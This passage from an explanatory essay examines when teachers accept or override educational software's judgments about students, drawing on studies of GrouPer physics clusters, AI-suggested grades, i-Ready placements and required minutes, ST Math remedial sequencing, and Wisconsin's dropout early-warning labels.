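The researchers chose five groups using a statistic that compares how tightly the students cluster with how tightly they would cluster if there were no real groups. The software then matched each teacher's students to these five profiles. The software cannot interpret the profiles in terms of physics, so experts in physics education examined the questions each group had missed and described its difficulties.

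| Group | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| G1 | Trouble with three-dimensional diagrams and the direction of a magnet's field |
| G2 | Trouble with the period and arc length of circular motion |
| G3 | The difficulties of G1 and G2, plus trouble finding the direction of a force and putting a problem into physical terms |
| G4 | Many difficulties, but knows the main formulas and can read a ratio from an equation |
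| G5 | Difficulties with everything |

A student near the border between two profiles can change groups because of one answer. Suppose that only questions 6, 17 and 18 counted, and that the average scores on them were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in G1 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in G3. A student who misses only question 6 is much closer to G1, with a squared distance of 0.03 compared with 1.29 for G3. If she also misses question 18, the squared distances become 0.83 for G1 and 0.69 for G3, so she moves to G3. One answer matters less when there are 17 questions, but a single misunderstanding can cause several wrong answers if the questions build on one another.

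Standard k-means also puts every student in a group, even a student who resembles none of the groups. A group's profile may also not fit every member. GrouPer colours a question green for a group when at least 80% of its students succeed, so up to one in five may have failed it. The teachers in the study saw the colours but not the percentages, although the interviewer told them that students matched their groups only approximately.

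### When a placement contradicts the teacher

Levy and colleagues interviewed ten of the 34 teachers whose students had answered the questionnaire. They had a median of 20 years' teaching experience and already used PeTeL. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes in spring 2021, each teacher looked at three dashboards about their own students, always in the same order. Dashboard A showed each student's marks on each question, B showed the five groups with students' names, and C added the experts' descriptions. The interviewer asked how well each dashboard matched the teacher's view of the class.

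One teacher immediately accepted a surprising result from dashboard B, deciding that two very good students had gone off track on the topic. The teacher planned to invite three students they would otherwise "never have thought" of inviting to a tutoring session. The software corrected the teacher's assumption that good students don't need help, or at least led the teacher to look again.

Other teachers looked for reasons the placement might be misleading. One described a wise and systematic student who was very anxious about making mistakes. Another had a girl in G4 "who gives up after one second". A teacher thought some students might have just clicked on something to submit the questionnaire. Teachers also blamed an unclear diagram and suggested that a mistake on one question might have carried over to the next.

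Some of these explanations rest on facts that no one could learn from the scores. The researchers had planned for students to answer the questionnaire in class within an hour, but one teacher had set it as homework, with open materials and possible help from a "phone buddy". That teacher therefore had good reason to doubt any placement that looked too favourable.

In another case, the teacher's reason was weaker. The teacher said that a student in G3 was "really an excellent student" and that something technical had possibly gone wrong. The teacher knew that answers often got messed up when students entered parameters, but gave no evidence that this had happened here apart from the surprising result.

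A surprising result makes a fault more likely, but the student's own answers may still be the more likely explanation. Suppose that faults spoil 5% of questionnaires, that half of the spoilt ones put a strong student in a low group, and that 10% of strong students whose questionnaires are not spoilt end up there too. Out of 1,000 strong students, 25 would then be in a low group because of a fault and 95 because of their own answers. A fault would explain 21% of the surprising results, about four times the general rate, but the other 79% would come from students who really had answered badly. The sensible response would be to look at the student's answers, which dashboard A makes easy.

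Levy and colleagues counted the topics teachers talked about. They did not report how often teachers rejected a placement, or test whether the teachers or the tool was right. Three of the researchers, Nazaretsky, Walter and Alexandron, also helped design the tool.

### Is it confirmation bias?

*Confirmation bias and trust*, a September 2021 workshop paper by Nazaretsky, Cukurova, Ariely and Alexandron, reports the views of science teachers who had used several kinds of AI-based tools. The teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected the software to be absolutely correct, even on tasks that may have no single correct answer, such as grading open-ended questions.

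Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Teachers who are reluctant to accept advice that contradicts their own judgment may be showing this bias, but they may also be reasoning well from better information.

Suppose a teacher is 90% sure that a student understands circular motion, but the software puts him in a low group. It places 15% of students who understand the topic in that group, and 75% of those who do not. The probability that he understands the topic and is placed there is 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135, and the probability that he does not understand it and is placed there is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. The teacher should now be 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.075) = 64% sure that he understands it. She is right to think that the software has probably misplaced him, but if she is still 90% sure, she has ignored the evidence. She would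 reject the placement in either case, so an interviewer who asks only whether she accepts it cannot tell whether she has considered the evidence.

The workshop paper describes its findings as initial, and they concern teachers' opinions and attitudes. They make it reasonable to suspect confirmation bias, but showing that teachers discount good advice would require checking the advice against what the students actually knew.

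Expecting software to be perfect may do more damage. A teacher who expects this can dismiss it after one visible mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Two experienced teachers may grade the same open-ended answer differently, and then any grade the software gives will contradict at least one of them.

The explanations that Levy and colleagues quote may also show a pattern of unfairness. Teachers put a good student's poor result down to anxiety or technical faults, and a weak student's good result down to help from a friend. Each explanation may be true, but a teacher who uses both kinds freely can keep the same opinion of every student whatever the results are. That teacher then gives no credit to students with a poor reputation when they improve, and no help to students with a good reputation when they do badly.

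### When teachers believe the software too easily

Another experiment found that teachers resisted wrong suggestions too little. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos gave teachers a piece of student work and a suggested score of five out of ten, which was labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. The suggested score was always wrong. According to PsyPost, an objective checklist gave the work eight points in one version and two in the other. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

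When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it had the AI label. The label made no statistically significant difference when the score was too lenient, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. Megalokonomou concluded that teachers were deferring to AI without questioning it enough, but the result for lenient scores does not support this as a general rule.

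Both results can be true of the same teacher. The Israeli teachers were judging placements of students they knew, so they already had opinions to defend. In the grading experiment, teachers were grading work by students they presumably didn't know, so the suggested score may have influenced them more. If so, a teacher is most likely to resist the software's advice about students she knows well and to accept its errors about those she barely knows, such as a quiet student in a new class. No one has tested this in the same group of teachers.

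The experiment also shows that a correction can come from habit. Silicon Canals reports that when teachers saw the human label, their grades differed from the correct grade by an average of 1.384 points for the harsh score and 1.930 for the lenient one. Leaving the suggested five unchanged would have produced a gap of three points either way, so teachers were on average more accurate than the suggestion. But the researchers report that teachers tended to raise grades in both versions. This brought them closer to the correct grade when the score was too low and took them further away when it was too high, so a teacher who usually raises grades will look perceptive whenever the software is too strict.

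### Distrust and misreading

A teacher may reject a placement because she has misunderstood it. On dashboard B, teachers mostly talked about how well students had done overall on the questionnaire, and Levy and colleagues suggest that they may have read the five groups as a ranking. That reading is partly right, since G3 has all the difficulties of G1 and G2, and G5 has difficulties with everything. But G1 and G2 have different difficulties, so neither is simply better. A teacher who reads "G2" as "second best" may object that the student deserves first place, when the useful information is that he has trouble with arc length.

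The experts' descriptions seem to have helped. With dashboard C, nine of the ten teachers talked about particular pieces of physics knowledge, while only two had done so with A or B. Their plans also became more specific and included, for example, revision groups for particular difficulties. But C always came last, after the teachers had already looked at the same students, and the interviewer asked what it added to the earlier dashboards. The study therefore cannot show how much of the change was due to the descriptions.

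An earlier conference summary, *Teachers’ Noticing of data Presented by a Learning Analytic Tool* by Yerushalmi, Chen and colleagues, appears to draw on the same ten interviews but is less favourable. It reports that teachers had difficulty noticing the information that only GrouPer provides. A teacher's failure to act on information she hasn't noticed is not evidence that she distrusts it.

*Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation* (Pozdniakov, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) studied misreading more directly. In the study, 23 teachers thought aloud while they used dashboards about groups of students working together over Zoom and Google Docs. Some dashboards had plain charts, while others offered guidance such as highlighted data points and explanatory text. The researchers also took account of each teacher's visualization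 literacy, the ability to read charts and draw correct conclusions from them.

Teachers with low visualization literacy gave shallower interpretations and commonly relied on a single chart, while those with high literacy often combined several. Yet literacy was not significantly associated with whether they completed the tasks correctly. The study included 23 teachers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that a brief explanation should not be taken as a sign that a teacher has misread the screen, since she may have found the one chart that answered the question.

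Guidance did not lead to deeper interpretations either. Some guidance helped teachers complete tasks correctly, but too much seemed to distract them, for instance when a text summary appeared next to the chart it described. So designers cannot assume that more explanation will overcome teachers' resistance.

The content of an explanation may matter more than the amount. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance of AI*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues compared ways of explaining recommendations to teachers. Explanations in terms of the subject worked better than explanations in terms of the data, and teachers who understood a recommendation better tended to trust and accept it more. This fits the teachers' response to dashboard C. A physics teacher can check "He confuses the period with the speed" with one question at the board, but she can't do that with "his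 answers resemble those of cluster 3".

Researchers could separate misreading from distrust by asking a teacher what a placement means before asking whether she believes it. If she thinks G2 is a rank, she needs a better explanation of the groups. If she describes the group's difficulty correctly but says the student doesn't have it, she disagrees with the software.

### Training teachers to trust

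Nazaretsky and colleagues also developed a questionnaire to measure teachers' trust in AI-based educational technology and a training programme to raise it. Nazaretsky reports that such training can lead teachers to trust AI-powered recommendations more and, as a result, to be more willing to use the technology in their teaching. The team examined how teachers who had completed the programme talked about it. These teachers' comments can show which fears and misconceptions had faded, but teachers who finish a course on AI may have been more open to it from the start.

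Other trainers now use surveys for the same purpose. *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers’ Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology* (2026) describes a 52-item survey that 121 kindergarten through high school teachers answered before and after a two-day workshop. The survey covers both trust and teaching skills.

A rise on such a scale is an improvement only if the teachers had trusted the software too little. Training could raise trust in good and bad advice equally. In the grading experiment, more trust in the harsh AI score would have made teachers' grades worse. A better test would give teachers a mix of correct and incorrect placements before and after the course, and count how many of each they accepted. After successful training, teachers would accept more of the correct placements but no more of the incorrect ones.

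*Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2021) similarly argues that software should help teachers trust its recommendations when they are trustworthy and question or override them otherwise, for example by showing how uncertain an estimate is. It answers the objection that this openness would reduce trust by saying that transparency can increase trust overall if users also have meaningful control. GrouPer could apply this by marking students who are almost as close to a second group as to their own and letting the teacher move them.

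### The reasons teachers give

Teachers' stated reasons for doubting or not using a recommendation fall into four kinds, which need different responses.

**Missing context** covers information the software lacks about the student or the day. The Israeli teachers mentioned anxiety, mood, lack of persistence, other commitments and the time of day. Two also pointed to timing, because some students had answered just after revising for an exam and others perhaps before practising enough. This category also includes language, disability and the MATHia teacher's remark that a student may simply need a break that day.

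Teachers could reasonably distrust labels that ignore where a student started, as the lesson-count example at the beginning shows, but there is little evidence here that this objection drives their decisions. None of the Israeli teachers quoted makes this complaint. Their remarks about practice come closest, but those concern what the class had covered, not how far a student had progressed. GrouPer would also be a poor test of the objection because it shows one questionnaire and no earlier results.

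**Doubts about the measure** concern the unclear diagram, the errors that carry over and the mistakes in entering answers. Teachers may also trust software in one subject but not in another. EducationHQ reports that a teacher in the grading experiment called AI "fair and accurate in science subjects" but thought it lacked the emotional flexibility to grade humanities work.

**Lack of time** can look like distrust in the records. When the Israeli teachers interpreted the dashboards, more than half of their remarks were about individual students. When they planned a response, only 19 of 80 remarks were about individuals, compared with 36 about groups and 25 about the whole class. Levy and colleagues suggest that teachers lacked the time and attention to turn what they knew about each student into individual help. Teachers can also accept software because it saves time. One teacher liked dashboard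 C because it meant not having to check every student, and Feldman-Maggor and colleagues found that the prospect of less work affected whether teachers adopted such tools.

**Professional responsibility** means that the teacher has to answer for the decision. Levy and colleagues argue that a teacher therefore needs to understand an algorithm's margin of error before acting on its recommendation. If a student is offended at being put in a revision group, the teacher would struggle to justify the decision by saying only that his nearest profile was G4.

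Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, suggest that responsibility also depends on the relationship between teacher and student. They showed 15 teachers and 16 school students in Germany storyboards of possible classroom situations about who should control the choice of material, help, data sharing and collaboration. They then matched 438 themes from the conversations to find where the two groups agreed. The groups differed on how much they trusted AI, data sharing, and the social and emotional side of learning. How teachers and students wanted to deal with the software depended largely on their relationship outside it.

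In earlier research that Nagashima and colleagues summarise, students wanted more say over whom they worked with, while teachers wanted to control the pairs because friends may chat about other things. A teacher who overrides a pairing may therefore be overriding the students' preferences as well as the software's recommendation, and giving teachers control does not settle whose preference is fairer. These are reactions to imagined or early systems, and teachers who tried Lumilo became more interested in advice after wearing it.

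Many of the reasons can be checked without much effort. The checks in this table are suggestions, not steps that the Israeli teachers took.

| Teacher's explanation | Kind of reason | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| He is anxious about mistakes | Missing context | Ask him a similar question in conversation |
| She answered just after revising | Missing context | Compare the dates, then ask again in two weeks |
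| A friend may have helped | Doubt about the measure | Repeat two questions in class |
| The diagram is unclear | Doubt about the measure | See whether strong students elsewhere missed it |
| The answer went wrong on entry | Doubt about the measure | Look at what the student entered |

### Does the teacher know more?

Teachers and designers often defend overrides by arguing that the teacher should decide because she knows more about the student. This argument holds only if her knowledge is real, relevant to the decision, and missing from the software's data.

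Confirmation bias can keep the first condition from being met. "She is an excellent student" may summarise two years of careful observation, or it may be an impression from September that the teacher has never revised. The teacher's experience does not show which it is, since a teacher with 20 years in the classroom may have known this student for only a few weeks.

Relevance depends on what the teacher is deciding. If the anxious student understands magnetic fields but panics during tests, he does not need the revision group on magnetic fields, and the teacher is right to take him out. But if the teacher is deciding whether he is ready for a timed exam, his anxiety is part of the problem, not a reason to discount the result. The girl who gives up after a second may know more physics than her score reflects, but she still needs help, perhaps more with persistence than with formulas.

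The third condition favours the teachers who used GrouPer. The software had only 17 answers per student, so it lacked almost everything a teacher knew from lessons, homework and conversation. A teacher has a weaker case for overriding software that has a long record of the student's work. If she lowers a student's level because she has watched him get the software's exercises wrong, she is counting mistakes that the software has already counted.

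Designers could give the software the context that the teacher has and it lacks, but this can create a new problem. Education Week (2026) reports on a study by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of an AI tool that gives feedback on writing. Information about a student's race, gender, language, disability, achievement or motivation could significantly change the kind and quality of the feedback. In one example, the feedback was to split a long sentence to help readers who struggle with such sentences. With no background specified, the feedback was to add more specific examples or evidence, which demands more of the student's argument. The study shows that more context does not guarantee a fairer decision. It does not show that teachers use context better, because a teacher who hears that a student has a disability can make the same mistake.

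Even if all three conditions hold, the teacher still has to weigh what she knows against the software's evidence. The teachers in the grading experiment had the student's work in front of them, but their grades differed from the correct one by well over a point on average.

A school could test whether a teacher's distrust is justified by asking her to group her students before she sees the software's placements. Where her placement of a student differs from the software's, the student would answer a few new questions on the disputed topic, and someone who knows neither placement would mark them. Suppose this produces 40 disagreements, with the following results.

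| The software placed the student | Disagreements | Teacher right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the teacher did | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Higher than the teacher did | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 12 |

In this invented case, the teacher is right 70% of the time, so overriding every placement would be more accurate than overriding none. But she is right about 88% of the students she rates higher than the software does and only 40% of those she rates lower, so she would do better still to override only the software's low placements. If she also overrode the high ones, nine students who understood the topic would end up in groups below their level.

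## Grade-level labels and required software time: i-Ready and Summit Learning

When software places a student too low, a teacher who notices can help only if she can give the student different work. In many American schools, this depends partly on how much time the district requires students to spend on i-Ready, a reading and math program from Curriculum Associates. The company says about a third of American students use it, according to Koumpilova of the education news site Chalkbeat.

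### From a test to a list of lessons

i-Ready combines a test with online lessons. Schools long knew the test as i-Ready Diagnostic, but Curriculum Associates' *Growth That Doesn't Happen by Accident* (2026), a marketing profile of a Michigan school district, gives its new name, i-Ready Inform. The program turns a student's answers into lessons as follows:

1. The student takes a multiple-choice test in each subject three times a year. The questions get harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones.
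2. The software gives the student a grade-level placement in each domain of the subject, such as Measurement and Data.
3. The placement determines where the student starts in that domain, and a sequence called "My Path" supplies the lessons.

A placement such as "kindergarten level" is a status label that leaves out most of what the test recorded. Karabell's *Beyond iReady* describes two second graders who both score at kindergarten level in Measurement and Data. One does not know the English words for units of measurement, and the other cannot interpret graphs. Both start with the same lesson, on comparing length and height. Karabell wrote the article for a parents' group that campaigns against i-Ready, and the example may be hypothetical. But the same problem would arise in any program that chooses the first lesson from the placement alone.

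A wrong placement can also last a long time. A student who rushes through the September test may not be tested again for months. At 45 minutes a week, that student could spend nine hours over twelve weeks on a sequence of lessons that started too low.

### What the teacher can see and change

Karabell says teachers cannot see students' assessment results or lessons. That claim is too strong if it includes scores, because a principal in the Michigan profile describes using the data to see which students need help in an area. Karabell probably means that teachers cannot see the questions or the student's answers. If so, a teacher who doubts a placement has less information than the Israeli physics teachers, who could look up how each student had done on each question.

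Teachers have generally been able to switch a My Path domain off or on, change a student's next lesson and assign extra lessons outside the sequence. The details vary between versions, and Curriculum Associates (2026) announced more updates in September for the current school year. In principle, a teacher can override a placement by changing the lessons that follow from it, but she cannot change the label itself, which stays until the next test.

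Summit Learning shows pace on a timeline of the year's units and projects. A vertical line marks today's date, so students and teachers can see which unfinished work is late. Summit Public Schools, a California charter school network, developed the platform with help from Facebook engineers. Students work through online materials at their own speed and take a short test at the end of each unit. Teachers can adapt the materials and projects, and they grade the projects themselves.

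Like OOL's pacing bar, Summit's line follows the calendar, so a student who spends three extra weeks on ratios because she wants to understand them falls behind it, even if her teacher thinks the time was well spent. The teacher can tell her that, but she still sees the line every time she logs in.

### The dispute of 2026

The local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that Curriculum Associates recommends about 30 to 49 minutes of personalised lessons per subject each week, which the company describes as less than ten minutes a day. Some teachers say their schools require far more.

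The harshest account is Wooden's essay in the online magazine UnHerd, which also appears under the title *i-Ready*, with "snake oil" in its subtitle. Wooden is plainly hostile to the program, and the teachers quoted are critics. Their testimony is about particular schools and cannot show how common such experiences are.

Benjamin Coleman, who taught mathematics and technology in Fall River, Massachusetts, says his principal ordered three hours of i-Ready a week for each class, out of five hours of lessons. That is nearly four times the top of the publisher's range, and Coleman says the order made him decide to leave. A West Virginia teacher, called "Mr. J" in the essay, says he was reprimanded after officials noticed that his students were not reaching the weekly minimum. A director of mathematics at a Californian charter school says the tests alone take up three to six weeks of teaching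 a year.

Coleman also disputed the program's report that his class could not solve basic geometry problems. He says he "knew for a fact" that they could work out the missing angles in a right-angled triangle. Both could be true, because the test covers geometry in general, possibly in words the class had not met, and the students may have been good only at the type of problem they had just practised. Coleman's own explanation is that many students rushed or gamed the test and then got weeks of lessons that were too easy. A few triangle problems on paper would have shown whether the students had the skill, but not why they had done badly on the test.

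Parents and students object to the lessons as well as the time. One father told Chalkbeat that i-Ready was "just a bunch of digital busy work" and stressed his child out. In Charlotte, North Carolina, a sixth grader started a petition against the program, and about 100 students at her school signed it. She told the local public radio station, WFAE, that some students find the lessons too hard or too easy and that nobody can skip the narration (*Debate grows over classroom tech as Charlotte families question i-Ready*, 2026). The school board nevertheless approved a contract worth more than $4 million on 23 June (Farrell, *After a tense hearing, Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools approves digital learning platform*, 2026).

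Other educators defend the program. Richard Brown, an administrator in Hempstead, New York, told Newsday that he had seen its benefits as a school principal. Altavena (2026), in *‘Very hysterical’*, reports polls in which most parents support classroom laptops and AI tools as long as there are guardrails, though parents who hold that view could still object to three hours a week of i-Ready.

Curriculum Associates, which publishes i-Ready, did not respond to UnHerd's requests for comment, but it told WFAE that i-Ready supports teachers by showing where students need help and giving them more practice. In the company's *EdTech in the Classroom This Fall* (2026), its vice president Mary Wall argues that technology can complement good teaching and discussion and leave teachers more time for targeted instruction. In August, the company also said it was committed to minimising unnecessary screen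 time. These replies answer objections to i-Ready when it is used as the publisher recommends, but they do not help a teacher whose school has ordered three hours.

The publisher also cites its own research, in which North Carolina students who used i-Ready "with fidelity", meaning roughly as recommended, had higher state test scores. But following the recommendations is easier for students who attend regularly and finish what they start, and these students would probably score higher even without i-Ready.

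### Free to disagree, unable to act

Suppose a teacher has five hours of mathematics a week and is sure that i-Ready has placed a boy too low. If the district requires 45 minutes of i-Ready a week, the software takes 15% of the time, and she can spend the rest teaching him what she thinks he needs. If the district requires three hours, the software takes 60%, leaving her only two hours a week to act on her judgment.

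The teacher could still change the student's lessons within the required three hours, if her version of i-Ready lets her and she knows how. But she can't replace that time with working through problems together on paper, even if she thinks he would learn more that way, because work on paper doesn't count toward his minutes.

Schools or districts turn the publisher's recommended software time into a requirement. In the Cognitive Tutor trial, too, the school explained much more about overrides than the individual teacher did. Administrators who have spent millions on a program want students to use it, and a required minimum can stop a teacher from abandoning it after one bad week. It also treats every class alike, at least formally.

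Evidence from ST Math, a program that teaches mathematics through visual puzzles, suggests that extra minutes may achieve little. Proving Ground, a research project at Harvard University, tested emails that told teachers how much their students were using the program. Use rose substantially, but any effect on test scores was too small to measure with the available sample. In an earlier, non-randomised comparison by the same researchers, students who increased their use by about 30 minutes a week between autumn and spring gained an extra 0.04 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. i-Ready may work better or worse, but an administrator who reprimands a teacher over minutes should have better evidence than this that the minutes matter.

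### Who gets the software time?

A uniform target would give students below grade level the same time on the software as everybody else. In *How K-8 Schools Use Digital Learning Materials*, a draft working paper from Northwestern University, Guan (2023) examined whether these students get equal time. The paper covers fourth graders who used i-Ready in four school years between 2017 and 2022, leaving out 2019–20 because the pandemic made the data unreliable. Students count as "on-grade" if the autumn test placed them at or above their grade, and as "below-grade" otherwise.

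Lesson use varied by type of school. In "gradewide-use" schools, more than 80% of the students who took the test went on to use the lessons. Students used them in 17 or 18 weeks of the year, for a total of 17 to 18 hours per subject. In "limited-use" schools, students used them in only about five weeks, for four and a half hours. Some limited-use schools recorded no lesson time at all for on-grade students, so they apparently reserved the software for students who were behind.

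In schools where whole grades used i-Ready, students working at grade level spent somewhat more time on it. The table shows the average hours of mathematics lessons per year in such schools that had used i-Ready since before the pandemic.

| Share of students on-grade | Below-grade, 2017–18 | On-grade, 2017–18 | Below-grade, 2021–22 | On-grade, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 13.5 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
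| 10–50% | 15.8 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 50% or more | 14.5 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 18.0 |

In the lowest-achieving schools, the gap grew from 0.9 hours to 3.7. Guan considers the widening significant only there, although the averages moved the same way in the other schools. A gap of 3.7 hours is modest compared with the variation among students in these schools, where the standard deviations after the pandemic were about 10 hours for below-grade students and 14 for on-grade students. Such schools also have few on-grade students. A grade of 60 would have at most six.

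Coleman's three hours was far from typical, at least for fourth graders up to 2022. Students in gradewide-use schools averaged 57 minutes of mathematics in the weeks when they used i-Ready, which is above the recommended range. Averaged over a school year of about 36 weeks, they spent roughly half an hour a week.

More software time does not necessarily mean more help. Guan suggests that on-grade students may do extra lessons as homework, and Curriculum Associates states in a form that students can open its digital materials at home. Higher-level lessons also tend to take longer. Or teachers may put on-grade students on the software so that they can work with the others in person, in which case below-grade students are getting more of the teacher's time, the scarcer resource. The study gives no sign that below-grade students in gradewide-use schools are getting most of the software time.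 It cannot show whether they are better or worse off for this, because its records cannot distinguish these explanations and it did not measure learning.

### Easier lessons first: the ST Math study

How students use their software time may matter more than how much they get. i-Ready can start a fourth grader on second-grade lessons, on the theory that she needs them to learn fourth-grade mathematics. Baloch, Kane and colleagues (2022) tested that theory in a different program in *The Uncertain Role of Educational Software in Remediating Student Learning*. Their paper does not name the program, but its vendor, MIND Research Institute, identifies it as ST Math in *Keep Students on Grade Level in ST Math, Even if They’re Behind*, which quotes one of the researchers on the result.

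By default, ST Math gives all students the syllabus for their own grade, without using a diagnostic test to place them. In the version studied, teachers could reorder the syllabus but not add material from other grades. School leaders in three education agencies suspected that this was why weaker students used the program less. For 2016–17, the vendor therefore built a modified sequence for grades 3 to 6 that began with six or seven learning objectives from earlier grades. It sent each student the assigned version directly, which made teachers less likely to change it.

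Students who had scored in roughly the bottom quarter on the previous spring's mathematics test got the modified sequence, and the others got the default. The first group was weaker to begin with, so comparing the two whole groups would not isolate the effect of the sequence. But students at the 24th and 26th percentiles are nearly alike, and a single guess on the test could have put either of them on the other side of the cut-off. If students just below the cut-off do noticeably better or worse than those just above it, the sequence is the likely cause, provided that nothing else changes at that point.

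This method is called regression discontinuity. The researchers used the 782 students within 15 percentile points of the cut-off, out of 2,852, and fitted a line to the results on each side:

outcome = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × *T* + adjustments

*D* is the student's distance from the cut-off in percentile points, and *T* is 1 for students who got the modified sequence and 0 for the rest. The *c* and *d* terms allow outcomes to rise with earlier scores at a different rate on each side of the cut-off. Both terms are zero at the cut-off, where *D* is zero, so *b* is the size of the jump between the two lines.

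| Outcome | Default group's average | Estimated effect of modified sequence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per week | 50.0 | +3.45 | 2.41 |
| Objectives completed per hour | 0.28 | +0.09 | 0.02 |
| Score on quizzes before an objective | 53% | less than 1 point | 3 points |
| Score on quizzes after an objective | 68% | −3 points | 3 points |
| Ever worked on a grade-level objective | 97% | −73 points | 6 points |
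| Spring mathematics test (standard deviations) | −0.55 | +0.06 | 0.08 |

Students with the modified sequence completed about a third more objectives per hour, but most never reached the material for their own grade. They did no better on quizzes, even though their material was easier and, by chance, they had scored higher on quizzes before the change.

The time needed to complete the earlier objectives explains much of the 73-point drop. At 0.37 objectives an hour and about 53 minutes a week, a student completes one objective every three weeks, so the six or seven earlier objectives take 18 to 21 weeks. The modified sequence started between October and December, which left little of the year for anything else. At the vendor's recommended 90 minutes a week and the same speed, students would have finished the earlier material in 11 to 13 weeks. The result therefore reflects a long sequence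 of earlier material combined with about an hour of software a week, and less earlier material or more weekly time might have led to a different result.

The study also does not show that the easier material harmed students' mathematics. The estimated effect on the spring test is slightly positive, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to +0.22, so a modest benefit and a small loss are both possible. In a separate analysis of state tests, the effect on mathematics was close to zero, but English scores fell by 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that teachers may have taken time from English so students could get through the longer sequence. But there was no such drop on the other English test, so the drop on the state test could also be due to chance.

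These estimates apply to students near the cut-off, so they provide little evidence about students far below it. A student at the fifth percentile may need the earlier material far more than one at the 24th. ST Math teaches almost entirely through pictures, so students who struggle with written problems may cope better with its grade-level content than with i-Ready's.

### Filling gaps or falling further behind

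The argument for easier material is that mathematics builds on itself. Education Next's *The Grade-Level Expectations Trap* argues that a seventh grader who never mastered key fifth- or sixth-grade ideas will miss more if her teacher continues with seventh-grade content, and her gaps will grow every year. On this view, giving all students the same lessons looks equal but works only for those who never fell behind.

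The opposing argument is that a fourth grader who spends the year on second- and third-grade lessons while her classmates do fourth-grade ones will start fifth grade further behind them, however well the lessons suited her, because nobody taught her the fourth-grade material. MIND Research Institute cites a report by the education organisation TNTP, which found that students who started behind closed more of the gap when they had greater access to grade-appropriate assignments. This is weak evidence that the assignments caused the progress, because teachers may have given harder assignments to classes that were already improving.

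Better evidence comes from a random-assignment study that did not involve software. Dee and Huffaker (2026) studied a district that put ninth graders with below-grade scores into Algebra I instead of a remedial class. By grade 11, their mathematics scores were about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the change had not lowered their classmates' scores. The district also trained the teachers, which may have contributed as much to the gain as the harder course did, so a school that moved students up without the training might not get the same result.

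MIND Research Institute, the vendor of ST Math, reports figures from a district in the south-western United States that used i-Ready to test its fourth graders. Most placed below grade level, but all of them eventually mastered the fourth-grade ST Math levels. Students who tested on grade level might need fewer than five tries at a difficult level, while those who tested at first-grade level averaged 20. The i-Ready label therefore predicted who would struggle, but it did not show that fourth-grade work was beyond them. Many of those 20 tries could have been guesses, and MIND has an interest in the conclusion because ST Math has no placement test.

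MIND Research Institute says a slower student may need up to 100 hours to complete a grade of ST Math. At the 53 minutes a week in Baloch and colleagues' study, that is about three school years. A slower student left on the default sequence therefore starts grade-level content in the first week but may not finish it that year.

Teachers may want to override a placement in either direction. A teacher using i-Ready may want to move a student up from a placement she considers too low, while ST Math's vendor says teachers often ask to move students down. Neither kind of request is inherently fairer. Moving a student down, for example, may spare him months of failure, or it may reflect low expectations.

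The fairness concern is greater for students who are still learning English, who made up 70% of the students in Baloch and colleagues' study. If such a student places low because of a test's wording rather than its mathematics, easier lessons address a gap the student does not have and keep them from content they could learn.

A compromise between the two sequences is to start students on grade-level content and teach earlier material only where they need it. Baloch and colleagues cite a second TNTP report, based on records from the mathematics program Zearn, in which students did better with this approach. That comparison was not randomised either. MIND Research Institute opposes moving students down a grade but accepts that teachers may assign selected earlier content to support a grade-level lesson. A sixth grader who is stuck on ratios might spend two days on equivalent fractions and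 then return to ratios with the class. To arrange this, her teacher needs to know which step she is missing and be able to change both her lessons and how long she spends on them.

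## A risk label that changed little: Wisconsin's dropout early warning system

Unlike an i-Ready placement, which describes what a student can do now, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicted whether a student in the middle grades would finish high school on time. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools these predictions, which labeled some students "high risk". The department did not require staff to act on them, so staff could follow the label, override it based on what they knew about the student, or never look at it.

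### From last year's records to "high risk"

According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the system used the previous year's attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and state test scores in English and mathematics. It also used the student's school and demographic details, including race, gender, disability and family income. In total, it used more than 40 pieces of information per student.

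A statistical model compared each student with earlier students whose outcomes the state knew. The model gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a student who took five years counted the same as one who dropped out. For example, the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

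Each score had a margin of error, and the label depended on both:

- *High risk*: the score plus the margin was below 78.5.
- *Low risk*: the score minus the margin was above 78.5.
- *Moderate risk*: 78.5 lay within the margin.

The department set the threshold at 78.5 to put a suitable number of students in each category, though schools could choose a different one. The margin was about three points for most students, so "high risk" usually meant a score below 75.5. A student with a score of 75 was labelled high risk even though her predicted chance of graduating on time was 75%. The system labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk.

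A student's label could also change without any change in the student. A student with a score of 74 would move from high risk to moderate if the margin around that score widened from three points to five. In 2016–17, a new state exam widened the margins for preliminary scores, so more students were labeled moderate.

The screen also rated attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results separately. Students absent for more than 20 days were rated high risk for attendance, and those suspended for three or more days were rated high risk for behaviour. These ratings gave a counsellor a better idea of what to do than the overall score did, but they mostly repeated information already in the school's records.

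### What schools did with it

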